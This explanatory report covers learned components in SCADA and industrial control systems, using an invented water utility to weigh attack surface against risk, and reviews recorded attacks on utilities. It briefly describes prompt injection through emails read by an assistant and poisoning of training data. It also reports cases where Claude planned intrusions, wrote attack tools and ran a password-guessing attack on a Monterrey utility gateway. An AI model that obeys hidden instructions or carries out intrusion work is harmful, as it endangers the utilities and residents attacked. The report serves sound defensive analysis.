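# Machine learning in SCADA and industrial control systems: added attack surface and safety assurance

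## SCADA systems and the learned components inside them

Operators use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems to monitor and control equipment spread over many sites, such as the pumps and tanks of a water utility, the substations of a power grid, or the compressors along a gas pipeline. SCADA is a type of operational technology (OT). The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment and detect or cause changes in it. A fault in OT can flood a street or leave a hospital without power, whereas one in an office network costs money and time.

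Utilities have automated their equipment for decades, and for most of that time engineers wrote out every step the software takes. For some newer software, developers instead fit a model to records of past operation, and the model's behaviour follows from that data. Such a learned component may forecast demand, flag odd readings, predict breakdowns or, in a few places, operate equipment. Utilities have also begun to use language models, which generate text in response to text. Each of these components can fail without being attacked, and each gives an attacker something new to tamper with. How serious a failure or attack is depends on where the component sits in the system and what its output can affect.

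### From the sensor to the office and back

An invented town water utility illustrates the path. Its one tank has a floor area of 200 m² and overflows when the water reaches 5.0 m. The greatest net inflow (water pumped in minus water the town draws out) is 0.1 m³ a second, or 6 m³ a minute, so the level rises by at most 0.03 m a minute. From a level of 4.0 m, the staff have at least 33 minutes before the tank overflows.

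A pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank turns the weight of the water above it into a small electric current. The current runs to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer in a cabinet beside the tank, which converts it into a water level, say 3.20 m. The PLC repeats one short program many times a second, reading its inputs, working through its logic and switching its outputs. If the program is written to stop the pump at a certain level, the pump stops there even if nobody in the control room is watching.

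Every few seconds, the SCADA server, a computer in the control room, collects the PLC's current values over cable or radio. It compares them with fixed alarm limits and passes them to the operator's screen, the human-machine interface. A copy goes to the historian, the database that stores the plant's past readings and commands. Data then cross a firewall from the historian into the business network, where planners, accountants and maintenance staff use them.

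A command follows the same path in the other direction. The operator clicks on a valve, the server writes a new value into the PLC, the PLC checks the command against its own logic, and a motor turns the valve. A position sensor on the valve then sends its reading back up the chain. The operator can't see the valve or the water from the control room, and relies on that reading to know that the valve has closed. Any model installed above the PLC also has only the numbers it receives.

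Engineers use the Purdue model to sort this equipment by its distance from the physical process. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) issued joint guidance with seven partner agencies on artificial intelligence (AI) in operational technology. It lists established or potential uses of AI for each Purdue level. The table below lists one of these uses for each level, along with the invented town's equipment at that level.

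| Purdue level | In the invented town | Example of an AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Level sensor, pump, valve | Readings that serve as training data |
| 1: local controllers | PLC beside the tank | A small pre-trained model in the controller that detects anomalies locally |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA server and operator's screen | A model that looks for early signs of equipment trouble and alerts operators |
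| 3: site-wide supervision | Historian | Prediction of maintenance needs from stored data |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office computers | Language models and agents that improve business workflows |

According to the guidance, predictive models typically sit at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Proposals from the power industry already go beyond this common practice.

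### Written rules, fitted models and language models

The oldest "intelligent" programs in control rooms are expert systems, which involve no machine learning and apply rules that engineers have gathered from human specialists and written down. PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), by an IEEE working group, describes an expert system as a knowledge base that holds the rules, an inference engine that applies them to incoming facts, and a user interface. In its example, if the current exceeds twice its nominal value, the current is high, and if the current is high, there is a fault. Given a current of 2.5 times nominal, the program concludes in two steps that there is a fault, and an engineer who doubts the answer can trace both steps. The engine can also work backwards from a suspected fault to the facts that would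 support it, which is useful for diagnosis.

Power companies began using expert systems in the 1980s, and alarm processing was a natural use for them. When a storm knocks out a line, within seconds breakers open, voltages shift and neighbouring equipment reports trouble. A major disturbance can set off hundreds if not thousands of alarms, according to *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic et al., 2021), a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory study for the US Department of Energy. A rule-based alarm processor condenses these alarms into a short statement of the probable cause.

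Rules cover only the cases their writers anticipated. ERCOT, which manages 90% of the electric load in Texas, gives an example in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). It checks its real-time market for abnormal prices, most of which come from erroneous data fed to the program that dispatches power plants. Its rule-based checker is slow and error-prone, and some problems could stay hidden for more than six months. ERCOT is building a replacement that combines statistical tests with learned models. It reports good early results but gives no figures.

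*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications in Modern Power Systems*, a chapter from the same national laboratory, identifies short-term forecasting of electricity demand with neural networks as one of the earliest uses of machine learning in the power industry. ERCOT's current tools make similar forecasts for newer equipment, predicting how much charge the grid's batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. These forecasts run two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. The main forecast is the average of seven models. For some extreme weather, ERCOT adds a neural network designed for sequences.

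An anomaly detector scores how far current readings depart from normal operation. A common design is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings into a few numbers and then rebuilds the full set from them. It is trained on data from normal operation, so it rebuilds normal readings well but abnormal ones badly, and the size of the error serves as the score.

Predictive maintenance applies similar methods to wear. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a fictional utility that wants thirty days' warning of generator failures. The stated risk, that the utility might replace equipment too early, is modest. Learned control carries more risk. It usually relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulated or real plant, receives a numerical reward for good results and gradually settles on the actions that bring the most reward. ERCOT's catalogue of techniques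 lists many possible uses for reinforcement learning, from voltage control to restoring power after a blackout, but none of them appears among the tools that ERCOT runs.

Language-model assistants differ from all of these in their inputs and outputs. A demand forecaster takes in fixed columns of numbers and returns a number, whereas an assistant takes in manuals, alarm lists, shift notes and questions, and returns prose. Developers usually build some randomness into assistants, so the same question can get different answers. ERCOT envisages assistants that search its documents, and others that use real-time SCADA data to recommend emergency steps such as load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers to save the rest of the grid. It acknowledges that they have little training data from the field, no safety guardrails, and poor adaptation to physical principles. Agents, unlike assistants,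 can carry out actions as well as propose them.

### Training, thresholds and retraining

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, from a handful in a simple model to millions or billions in a deep neural network. To train a model, software runs past records through the formula, compares the output with what happened, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats until the error stops falling.

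Suppose the invented town trains its anomaly detector on a year of unlabelled records from the historian. The model learns how the level changes when the pump runs, when the valve closes and when residents wake up. In service, it produces one score a minute. After a minute of filling at the full rate, the level should have risen by 0.03 m. If the reading has not changed, it differs from the expected value by 0.03 m, and the score rises.

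The software raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, which someone has to choose. Lowering the threshold catches more real problems, including small departures from normal, but also sends staff out to more tanks that have nothing wrong with them. With one score a minute, there are 1,440 chances a day for a false alarm, so a small change in the threshold can make a large difference to the number of false alarms on a night shift. The right threshold cannot be determined from the training data, because it depends on how serious a missed overflow is compared with a wasted trip.

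The data in historians is also lopsided, because plants run normally nearly all the time. Cassiadoro and colleagues list the scarcity of data on large events as one of the main obstacles to using machine learning on the grid. Simulation is one way around this. In a test of grid disturbance classification reported by PSRC, the developers trained their models on 3,495 simulated events and tested them on 81 real ones. This is sensible, but the result depends on how well the simulator matches the grid.

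Plants also change. When the town fits a stronger pump or connects a new housing estate, last year's records no longer describe how the tank behaves, and a model trained on them becomes less accurate. Engineers call this loss of accuracy drift, and they usually correct it by retraining the model on newer data. Most developers retrain offline, in one batch, and then install the new version, which for testing purposes is different software from the version that passed its acceptance tests. Some models learn online, updating with each reading, which keeps them current but means that nobody has tested the exact version now running. ERCOT expects to have to tune its models continuously because the grid keeps changing.

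### Four degrees of authority

A component's Purdue level shows where it sits but is a poor guide to what it can do to the plant. A model inside a PLC may only light a lamp, while a forecaster on a server far from the tank may determine when every pump runs. A better guide is how far a component's output reaches before a person or a simpler machine can stop it. Four degrees of reach are enough for most purposes, and the invented town has one component at each.

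Its anomaly detector observes the tank and outputs a score and sometimes an alarm. It doesn't affect the tank's behavior unless somebody responds.

The language-model assistant takes in alarms, manuals and shift notes, answers operators' questions and suggests what to do next. A person has to carry out the suggestions. How much protection this provides is disputed, because an operator who accepts every suggestion has in practice let the assistant decide.

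The demand forecaster sets targets. It predicts how much water the town will use over the coming day and writes a pump schedule from that prediction. The PLC follows the schedule using its ordinary logic, including any limits an engineer has programmed. A bad forecast can leave the tank low on a hot evening, because the schedule can take effect without anyone approving it.

The learned valve controller reads the tank's level and moves the inlet valve minute by minute, with no person in between. An error immediately changes the flow of water into the tank, although the tank's size still leaves some time to correct it.

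Published examples from the power industry fall on the same scale. ERCOT's price checker observes, and its proposed emergency assistant would advise. Siemens grid-management software, which Cassiadoro and colleagues list among real-world uses of AI, acts by adjusting parts of a network on its own as solar parks or new consumers connect. PSRC describes a neural network in line protection that operates very close to the equipment. After a fault, protective relays open one phase of a power line and close it again a moment later. The neural network detects whether the arc across the gap has gone out, because reclosing fails if it is still burning. The task is narrow and fast, and an operator could not do it by hand.

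### Safety and security

Engineers and security specialists often mean different things by protecting a plant. In the joint guidance, safety means physical safety, which requires control and protection equipment to work correctly so that the process does not hurt people or damage property. Engineers call this functional safety. Security means keeping information and information systems confidential, intact and available.

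Safety and security can fail separately. If the town's level sensor sticks at 3.2 m and the tank overflows into a road, safety has failed without any attacker. An intruder who copies the historian's data and leaves has breached security, but nobody is hurt, at least for now. If the intruder forges the level reading until the tank overflows, both have failed. Safety and security can also conflict. Locking an account after three wrong passwords is ordinary security practice, but locking an operator out of a control-room screen during an emergency could cause an accident.

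Learned components blur this division more than older equipment does. Drift and tampering can both cause a detector to miss an event, and the operator may have no quick way to tell which is responsible. The operator still needs to know the cause to choose a remedy, because retraining on recent data helps against drift but makes the problem worse if an attacker has altered those data.

### What utilities use today

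Cassiadoro and colleagues reported in 2021 that engineers had been applying AI techniques to power systems for more than thirty years, but that most of what researchers had proposed had never gone into service. They attributed this to several factors, including limited validation, poor data, restrictions on cloud computing and the wariness of control-room staff, who want tools they can trust and override by hand. They concluded that AI applications could help operators analyse the grid in real time but could not replace the existing real-time tools.

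More recent accounts from grid operators are more positive but still cautious. PJM (2024), which runs the largest power grid in the United States, sees enormous potential in AI after its own trials but does not expect to realise it quickly. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) draws on a survey of 110 experts and concludes that grid operators need to change how they organise research and development if AI is to advance faster without loss of testing quality and safety. ERCOT lists few tools in service and many obstacles: incomplete and scattered data, staff whose training is in power engineering, and security standards that limit the use of cloud services. PSRC's report illustrates two existing applications in grid protection and control (the arc detector and a program that searches for good relay settings) and seven that it calls emerging.

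Surveys of whole companies suggest much bolder use of AI. S&P Global found that 27% of energy and utility firms said they had integrated agentic AI across the organisation, against 18% of firms in all sectors, and that about a quarter of the AI projects funded in the past year aimed at full autonomy. Itron, which sells metering and grid equipment, reported in 2025 that 41% of North American utilities had fully integrated "AI, analytics, and grid edge intelligence", up from 25% a year before, according to Energy Central's *Here's how North American utilities are using AI*. Neither survey is good evidence of how control rooms use AI, because an agent that handles invoices counts towards S&P Global's total, and Itron's question bundles AI with analytics that many utilities already had. Utility Dive's examples from New York are probably more typical, and all involve observing or advising: predicting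 outages and electricity use, studying drone photographs of vegetation near power lines, and spotting equipment trouble before customers notice it.

The soundest figure for AI use at water utilities comes from a small survey. Rapp, Capener and Sowby (2023), in *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, drew a simple random sample of 49 large US utilities and found that 12 of them (24%) had used some form of AI. Most of the others planned to use it or might. Random sampling makes this better evidence than a poll of whoever chose to reply, but with only 49 utilities, the true share could be from about 15% to 38%. The sample also excluded small utilities, such as the one in the invented town.

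Newer evidence on the water sector is weaker and mixed. *Water Utilities Aren't Just Adopting AI*, by the pump maker Xylem, cites a count by the consultancy Bluefield Research of 107 utility-led AI initiatives across five world regions in 2025, but that count does not measure how common such projects are. The American Water Works Association's *State of the Water Industry Report* describes utilities as "cautiously exploring" AI, with cybersecurity as a particular worry. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater*, an August 2026 trade survey of 100 professionals, found AI "almost nonexistent" in the management of pipes, pumps and other assets, where predictive maintenance should be easiest to sell. Apart from S&P Global's figure on autonomous projects, none of these numbers distinguishes models that monitor equipment from models that control it.

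## Attack surface: what the term means and what a learned component adds

NIST's glossary defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to "enter, cause an effect on, or extract data from" the system. What an attacker gains by tampering with a model depends heavily on whether the model only monitors equipment or also controls it.

In the invented town, an intruder who logs in to the SCADA server enters the system, and a contractor who copies the historian extracts data from it. Somebody who interferes with the pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank causes an effect without doing either, because the PLC and everything above it now work with a false level. People who think of security mainly as passwords and firewalls can easily overlook the sensor, but this kind of influence matters a great deal for a learned component.

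Michael Howard of Microsoft introduced the idea informally for the Windows operating system. *An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2005) defined it formally in terms of the ways data enter and leave a system. Data can also enter indirectly, as when an attacker writes an item to a data store and the system later reads it, and they can pass through any number of other systems on the way. The town's detector works on data from the historian, so anyone who can alter those data on their way from the PLC can influence the detector, even without an account on the computer where it runs.

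Manadhata and Wing use their definition to compare two versions of a program, not to grade one program on its own. They identify the code an attacker can call, the open connections and the stored data the attacker can reach, then weigh each by the effort it takes the attacker and what the attacker gains. They prefer this to counting known bugs, since a count leaves out undiscovered bugs and gives equal weight to those that are easy and hard to exploit. The comparison can be inconclusive, because one version may have fewer open connections but expose more data. They demonstrated the method on a hypothetical mail server, so it is a useful way to think about a control room's attack surface but an untested way to measure it.

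### Surface is not the same as risk

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could use at or behind one of these points. The maintenance port on the town's PLC is part of the attack surface even if its software is flawless, while an unchanged factory password is a vulnerability. The most common wording in NIST's *vulnerability* entry describes a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. The word "trigger" extends the definition to accidents as well as attacks.

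The US Department of Homeland Security supplies the remaining terms in its *Risk Lexicon*. For DHS (2010), a threat is anyone or anything with the potential to do harm, whether a burglar or a flood. A consequence is the effect of an event, which analysts commonly measure in deaths and injuries, money, lost ability to do the job, and psychological harm. Risk is the potential for an unwanted outcome, as determined by its likelihood and its consequences. For deliberate attacks, analysts usually estimate the threat as the likelihood that somebody attempts the attack, and the vulnerability as the likelihood that the attempt succeeds. DHS does not insist on one formula for combining them, but the simplest is to multiply:

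risk = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt) × consequence

Attack surface affects the first two terms of this formula, though it is not a term itself. A larger surface gives an attacker more points to try and a better chance that one of them has a weakness. It does not affect the third term, which depends mostly on what the component can do to the plant.

Two of the town's components show how much attack surface and risk can differ. Suppose its anomaly detector runs on an office server, has a dozen points where someone could influence it, and can read plant data but not send commands. An attacker who tampers with it can cause false alarms or silence real ones. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance each year that someone tries this, that half of the attempts succeed, and that each success costs the town $2,000 in wasted trips. The risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × $2,000, or $100 a year.

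The learned valve controller runs in a locked cabinet beside the tank with no network connection. Its attack surface is a sixth of the detector's. An attacker can influence it only through the line from the level sensor and the port through which engineers load the model. Attempts are rarer, at 2% a year, and only a fifth succeed. But a successful attack can hold the valve open until the tank overflows, and an hour of overflow at the greatest net inflow puts 360 m³ of water into the street. If the damage comes to $500,000, the risk is 0.02 × 0.2 × $500,000, or $2,000 a year, which is twenty times the detector's.

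These figures are invented, and both depend on what else is in the plant. The detector's low figure assumes that the fixed high-level alarm still works. If the town switches that alarm off because the detector seems better, an attacker who silences the detector could let an overflow go unnoticed, and $2,000 would be too low an estimate of the damage. The controller's figure would fall if the PLC stopped the pump at a high level regardless of what the model did, provided that the stop didn't rely on the sensor whose readings the attacker had forged.

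### The argument that a learned component adds attack surface

CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI makes OT systems more complex and may create new attack surfaces, and they are most concerned about new paths that attackers can reach from the internet. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems*, reach a similar view in a survey of 101 studies. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

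1. A learned component draws data from many places.
2. Its behaviour depends on those data.
3. It needs extra software and computing, and often a connection to a vendor.
4. People or machines act on its output.
5. Therefore, installing a learned component gives attackers new ways to enter the plant's systems, affect them or take data from them.

A learned model adds to the attack surface even if nobody acts on its output. The argument includes the claim that somebody does because tampering with a model that everyone ignores does the plant little harm.

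A learned component draws on many sources. The town's demand forecaster needs past consumption, and a better one would also use weather forecasts and perhaps readings from customers' meters. A model can also increase what an attacker can do at an existing point of attack without adding a new one. The level sensor was there before the model, but an attacker who forges its reading can now also mislead the model.

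A better objection is that the plant can use one-way export, sending data out to the model and accepting nothing back. CISA and ASD's ACSC encourage this arrangement so that the AI system does not become a lasting path into the control network. It solves a large part of the problem, because an intruder who takes over the model's server has no connection back to the PLC. But it does not stop false readings from reaching the model, and the model's results still have to get back to the plant to be useful. For the detector, an engineer can read an alarm and telephone the control room. The forecaster's pump schedule, however, has to reach the PLC every day, and the valve controller cannot work without writing to the plant. One-way export therefore removes much of the added attack surface from a component that only observes, but much less from one that sets targets or acts.

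Learned components differ from older software most in their dependence on data. A fixed alarm limit of 4.5 m changes only when somebody edits it, but a detector learns its definition of normal from training records, so altering the records can change that definition. Kim and colleagues sort attacks on industrial AI into poisoning, which corrupts the training data; evasion, which disguises the inputs to a deployed model; and extraction, in which an attacker queries a model repeatedly to copy it or infer what is inside it. Forged inputs can also deceive a fixed alarm limit, but poisoning has no close equivalent there because nobody trains a fixed limit.

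But replacing older software with a model could leave the plant with a smaller attack surface overall. The old program may run on an operating system that no longer receives security updates, or have a remote login that everyone has forgotten. It may also perform badly, as ERCOT's rule-based price checker did. Manadhata and Wing's method is well suited to checking whether the surface shrinks, because it compares the versions before and after the change. It may not give a clear answer, though, if the new version closes some connections but exposes more data.

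This objection refutes the claim that every learned component enlarges the plant's total attack surface, but in practice it applies less often than one might expect. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell utilities to be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control when an AI system fails. A utility that follows this advice keeps the old component as a fallback, along with its attack surface.

The clearest real example of added attack surface comes from the extra software that a learned component brings. Rockwell Automation, a maker of industrial controllers, sells an embedded machine-learning product called FactoryTalk Analytics LogixAI. In September 2025 the company disclosed a high-severity flaw in the product, which its staff had found in routine testing and which it had already corrected, according to Rockwell Automation's *FactoryTalk Analytics LogixAI Exposed Redis DB* (2025). The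 flaw was in a database that came with the product. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-9364* (2025), a copy of the public vulnerability record, describes the database as too permissive, so that an attacker on the internal network could read sensitive data and possibly change it. CISA's *Rockwell Automation Analytics LogixAI* (2025) adds that the agency knew of no public exploitation and that attackers could not exploit the flaw remotely.

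This flaw is not specific to machine learning and could also occur in an accounting package. But the database was part of a machine-learning product, so a plant without that product did not have this exposure. This single case, with no known victim, is little evidence of how common such flaws are.

A utility can remove the need for a constant connection to the vendor's cloud by hosting the model on its own premises. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise buyers to ask whether a product allows this, because some OT devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work. However, the Rockwell flaw was open to someone already on the internal network, which is where on-site hosting puts the software. Updates also still need a route in, and the utility's own staff now have to install them. Small utilities may find this difficult, and a town with one part-time technician might be safer with a competent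 vendor's cloud than with a server that nobody patches. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop with government, industry and academic participants, identifies unequal resources as a major influence on how well operators can manage AI risks.

Crichton and colleagues also draw a comparison with the spread of network connections to infrastructure, which let operators monitor and run distant equipment but also gave attackers new ways in. Few utilities would now give up remote monitoring, so the precedent supports the claim that the attack surface grows, but it doesn't show that the technology was a mistake.

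The last objection is that, even granting all of this, a good detector prevents more harm than it invites. Infrastructure operators have used AI tools for cyber defence for many years, and Crichton and colleagues trace the scanning of security logs for anomalies back to the 1990s. Suppose that the invented town, even with its fixed alarms, has a 1% chance a year of a $500,000 overflow, an expected loss of $5,000. The detector adds $100 of risk. Leaving aside the price of the software, it makes up for that if it helps staff prevent only 2% of overflows. DHS calls this sort of calculation break-even analysis.

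On these numbers the objection holds by a wide margin, and it will often hold for components that only observe. But it is about risk and the argument above is about attack surface, so they can both be right. The benefit also has to be measured, and a detection rate from ordinary faults may not carry over to attacks. Attackers adapt to whatever protection they meet, as DHS notes, and one who knows about the detector will look for ways around it. The case for the valve controller is weaker, because it adds $2,000 of risk with no detection to offset it. Its advocates would have to find the benefit elsewhere, such as in steadier levels or lower pumping costs.

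### Where an attacker could influence a learned component

The table below lists the added points of influence. Integrity means that data and software are as their owners intended. Some models learn from labels, which are notes attached to past records, such as "pump fault". The last column gives the degree of authority at which tampering becomes dangerous to the plant rather than just annoying.

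| Point of influence | Who could reach it | Property lost | Authority that makes it dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live sensor inputs | Someone at the tank, or on the cable or radio link to the control room | Integrity | Acting; also observing, if staff have no other warning |
| Historian and labels | Plant and office staff, contractors, an intruder in the business network | Integrity; confidentiality if someone copies the records | Setting targets or acting |
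| Model file and machine-learning software | Administrators, an intruder on the same network, the maintainers of shared software libraries | Integrity and availability; confidentiality if someone copies the model | Setting targets or acting |
| Vendor cloud and updates | The vendor's staff, or an intruder at the vendor | Integrity, availability and confidentiality | Setting targets or acting |
| Retraining loop | Anyone who can influence readings over weeks or months | Integrity | Acting; also observing, if the detector comes to treat an attack as normal |
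| Documents that a language model reads | Anyone whose text ends up in a manual, an email or a shift note | Integrity; confidentiality if the assistant reveals what it has read | Advising; much more so if an agent can act |
| Outputs | Someone on the path to the screen or the PLC, or anyone who can query the model repeatedly | Integrity and availability; confidentiality through repeated queries | Advising, setting targets or acting |

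Passwords and firewalls can keep strangers away from the model file, but they protect sensor readings, the retraining loop and documents much less well, because the component is supposed to take in whatever arrives there. Someone who emails the utility has no access to its control room, but a language-model assistant that later reads the email may obey an instruction hidden in it. This is known as prompt injection.

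Interfering with the town's level sensor affects one tank, but a corrupted update from the vendor's cloud could reach every customer who installs it. A utility also has less control over that cloud than over any other part of the attack surface, because it can lock its own cabinets but has to take much of the vendor's security on trust. This is one reason CISA and ASD's ACSC want contracts to state where a product's models are hosted, what software it contains and when the operator can switch off its AI features.

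The authority column is only a rough guide, because operators may approve whatever an advisory model suggests, and simple equipment may limit how far a model with direct control can move the valve.

### How an expert system compares

An expert system has far fewer points of attack than a learned component. Its behaviour comes from written rules, so it has no training records to corrupt and no retraining loop. An attacker can still change the rules or give the system false information. It also runs on a computer with an operating system and a screen, which need the same protection as they would with any other software.

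A rule-based program might treat a current above twice its nominal value as high. An intruder with access to the rule base could raise the threshold to five times nominal, and the program would then miss faults it used to report. An engineer who suspects this can open the rule base and compare the number with a printed copy. A neural network may have a million parameters, and none of them has a meaning that a person could check this way. A utility can still verify that the model file has not changed since it was installed, as it can with a rule base, but it can't easily tell by reading the file whether the original was sound.

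An expert system that receives a false current reading will apply its rules correctly and still reach a false conclusion, and an attacker who knows a rule's threshold knows exactly how far a reading can go before the program reacts. The shorter list makes expert systems easier to inspect, which greatly helps a utility that has to satisfy itself that nobody has interfered, but it does not make them safe. The joint guidance concentrates on machine learning and language models because they involve more complex safety and security considerations, although CISA and ASD's ACSC say that utilities may also apply it to logic-based automation.

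### Plant data as a target

An attacker can benefit from a learned component without changing anything, by reading the data collected to train it. Training usually involves gathering records from many sources, cleaning them, aligning them in time and storing the result in one place. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan a more targeted effect on the plant's engineering.

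For example, an intruder who breaks into the SCADA server for the town's tank sees a list of numbered valves and readings, and may not know which of them matter. A year of aligned records would help explain them by showing which pump raises which level and how fast, at what level the pump usually stops, and how long the tank takes to fill. With notes from maintenance and alarm logs added, the records might also show which sensors are often wrong and how quickly the staff respond at night. Each of these facts is fairly harmless by itself, but together they describe how the plant behaves, which the model's developers wanted to know and an attacker would otherwise have to spend time working out.

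The agencies distinguish data by how long they stay useful. Network diagrams, equipment lists, logic diagrams and safety documents keep their value for years. A single pressure reading is soon out of date, but a model trained on such readings may retain patterns from them for much longer. An attacker who steals the model file could therefore learn from those patterns even after the original readings have been deleted. A small detector for one tank retains far less than a language model trained on the utility's manuals.

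The historian already held most of these records, but the model changes how many copies exist and who holds them. A developer may keep one on a laptop and the vendor another in its cloud, possibly in a country whose government can demand access. A utility can limit this by exporting only the columns a model needs and leaving out diagrams and safety documents. That is harder with a language-model assistant, whose usefulness to operators depends largely on access to those documents.

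### DOE's four categories of risk

The US Department of Energy's classification of AI risks includes attack surface but also covers other risks. In an interim assessment of critical energy infrastructure, prepared with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, DOE (2024) named four categories: unintentional AI failures, attacks on AI, hostile use of AI, and tampering with the AI software supply chain.

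Attacks against AI, such as forging readings, corrupting training records and stealing models, take place at the attack surface as NIST defines it. The "Secure AI" part of DOE's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* also covers these attacks. The programme is meant to harden the AI used to operate, control or defend US energy systems.

Supply chain compromise also counts, although it begins outside the utility, because the altered software library or vendor's model has to enter the plant through an update or installation file. The weak point may be at a company the utility has never heard of, such as a supplier to its supplier.

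The attack surface does not cover unintentional failures, such as the town's detector missing an overflow because of drift. However, a detector that performs badly on unusual readings will sometimes fail by chance, and an attacker who discovers this can supply such readings on purpose. Fixing that weakness reduces both risks, but counting entry points does not measure how often the detector fails without an attacker.

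Hostile uses of AI concern the attacker's tools, and people confuse them with attack surface more easily than any other category. An attacker can use a language model to write a convincing email to the town's technician whether or not the town has any AI of its own, so the town does not avoid this risk by refusing to buy a detector. In the terms of the formula, hostile use raises the chance that somebody attempts an attack and the chance that it succeeds, across the whole existing surface. It also makes exposed plant data more valuable to attackers. DOE planned to examine how much energy data is publicly available and how AI-enabled tools might exploit it, and Crichton and colleagues suggest that attackers could use AI to work out which systems and data flows to disrupt.

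The added threat from hostile use of AI is less certain. Crichton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that AI alone does not necessarily present a novel threat, since capable and motivated attackers were already targeting infrastructure. Later evidence suggests that this understated the threat. Kim and colleagues cite a November 2025 report by the AI company Anthropic about an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations, in which the company's model Claude did most of the tactical work and people mainly gave approval at a few key points.

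## Recorded attacks on utilities and the part AI played

News reports about attacks on utilities often merge three things: intruders' use of AI as a tool, possible tampering with AI that the utility itself runs, and attacks in which AI plays no known part. A utility deciding whether to install a model needs to distinguish these, because not installing any AI would avoid only the risk of tampering. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) covers the summer's attacks on American water systems together with a federal warning about AI-generated attack scripts, but only the warning mentions attackers using AI.

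### Attacks in which AI has no known part

On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit operational technology at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026). Most of the confirmed cases involved equipment for remote monitoring and control, including PLCs. The count overstates the effect on residents because the state included any system where investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not the water supply was affected (Michigan Public, *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks*, 2026).

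In the small city of Braham, the attack stopped the well that feeds the water tower. Staff noticed before any automatic alert reached them, isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in about 90 minutes, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems*. The tower holds about two days' supply, so nobody ran out of water. South St. Paul switched to manual operation and also maintained service.

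Similar attacks elsewhere did more harm. Cybersecurity Dive counts 12 affected states and reports that attackers changed passwords and temporarily left operators unable to monitor their systems. Some operators briefly suspended water service or dealt with sewage floods. Sabin reports that attackers affected water pressure in some towns, and that officials told residents there to boil their water as a precaution.

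The attacks don't seem to have required much skill. In The Bond Buyer's *Municipal water systems are hit by wave of cyberattacks*, Braham's mayor says the attackers came in through two internet ports that various Minnesota water systems used. CISA had updated a warning about attacks on internet-connected PLCs four days earlier. TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security* reports that the July attackers reached controllers without exploiting a conventional software flaw, and that 791 controllers of one common model were still reachable online on 17 November.

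US intelligence agencies judged that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). CBS News reported that investigators were also considering whether somebody else had posed as Iranian. The method resembles that of an earlier Iranian campaign. In late 2023 CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, broke into American water facilities' controllers, which were open to the internet and still had their default passwords, according to CISA's *IRGC Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023). In January 2024 a different group guessed the password to a control screen in Muleshoe, Texas, and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes, according to US Treasury records cited in Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*.

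Officials' public statements about Minnesota describe exposed equipment and do not mention AI. The attackers could still have used it, since asking a chatbot how a controller works would leave no trace in the controller. But attackers were already getting into water systems through exposed equipment in 2023, so AI isn't needed to explain what happened.

### Attackers who used AI

The clearest case of an attacker using AI against a utility is an intrusion at the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. It was part of a larger campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. The security company Gambit recovered the attacker's materials and asked the OT security vendor Dragos to help with the water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 recovered items, most of them AI-generated malicious scripts.

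The attacker broke into the utility's office network in January 2026 and used Anthropic's model Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools for it. OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data. While surveying the network, Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between the plant and the office. The attacker had not previously shown interest in industrial equipment, but Claude identified the gateway as a likely way into it and noted that the login page required only one password. Claude then compiled likely passwords and ran an automated guessing attack, which failed. Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had reached the plant's control equipment.

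Dragos concludes that the models added no new industrial technique. They relied on publicly available methods but produced in hours tools that would normally take days or weeks to write. This conclusion is fairly credible because Dragos could profit from a more alarming one. Its argument that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that utilities need to monitor their OT networks is closer to a sales pitch. In Monterrey, the attackers had already compromised the office network, but ordinary prevention worked at the gateway, where the password kept them out.

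The second case is less detailed but involves the controllers themselves. On 19 August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens S7 controllers in the United States. According to NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the attackers search for internet-reachable controllers with outdated software or with weak or default credentials. Their scripts pass for ordinary monitoring tools but can read and change a controller's memory and program. The targeted models include versions built for safety functions, which makes these attacks more worrying than an attack on a display.

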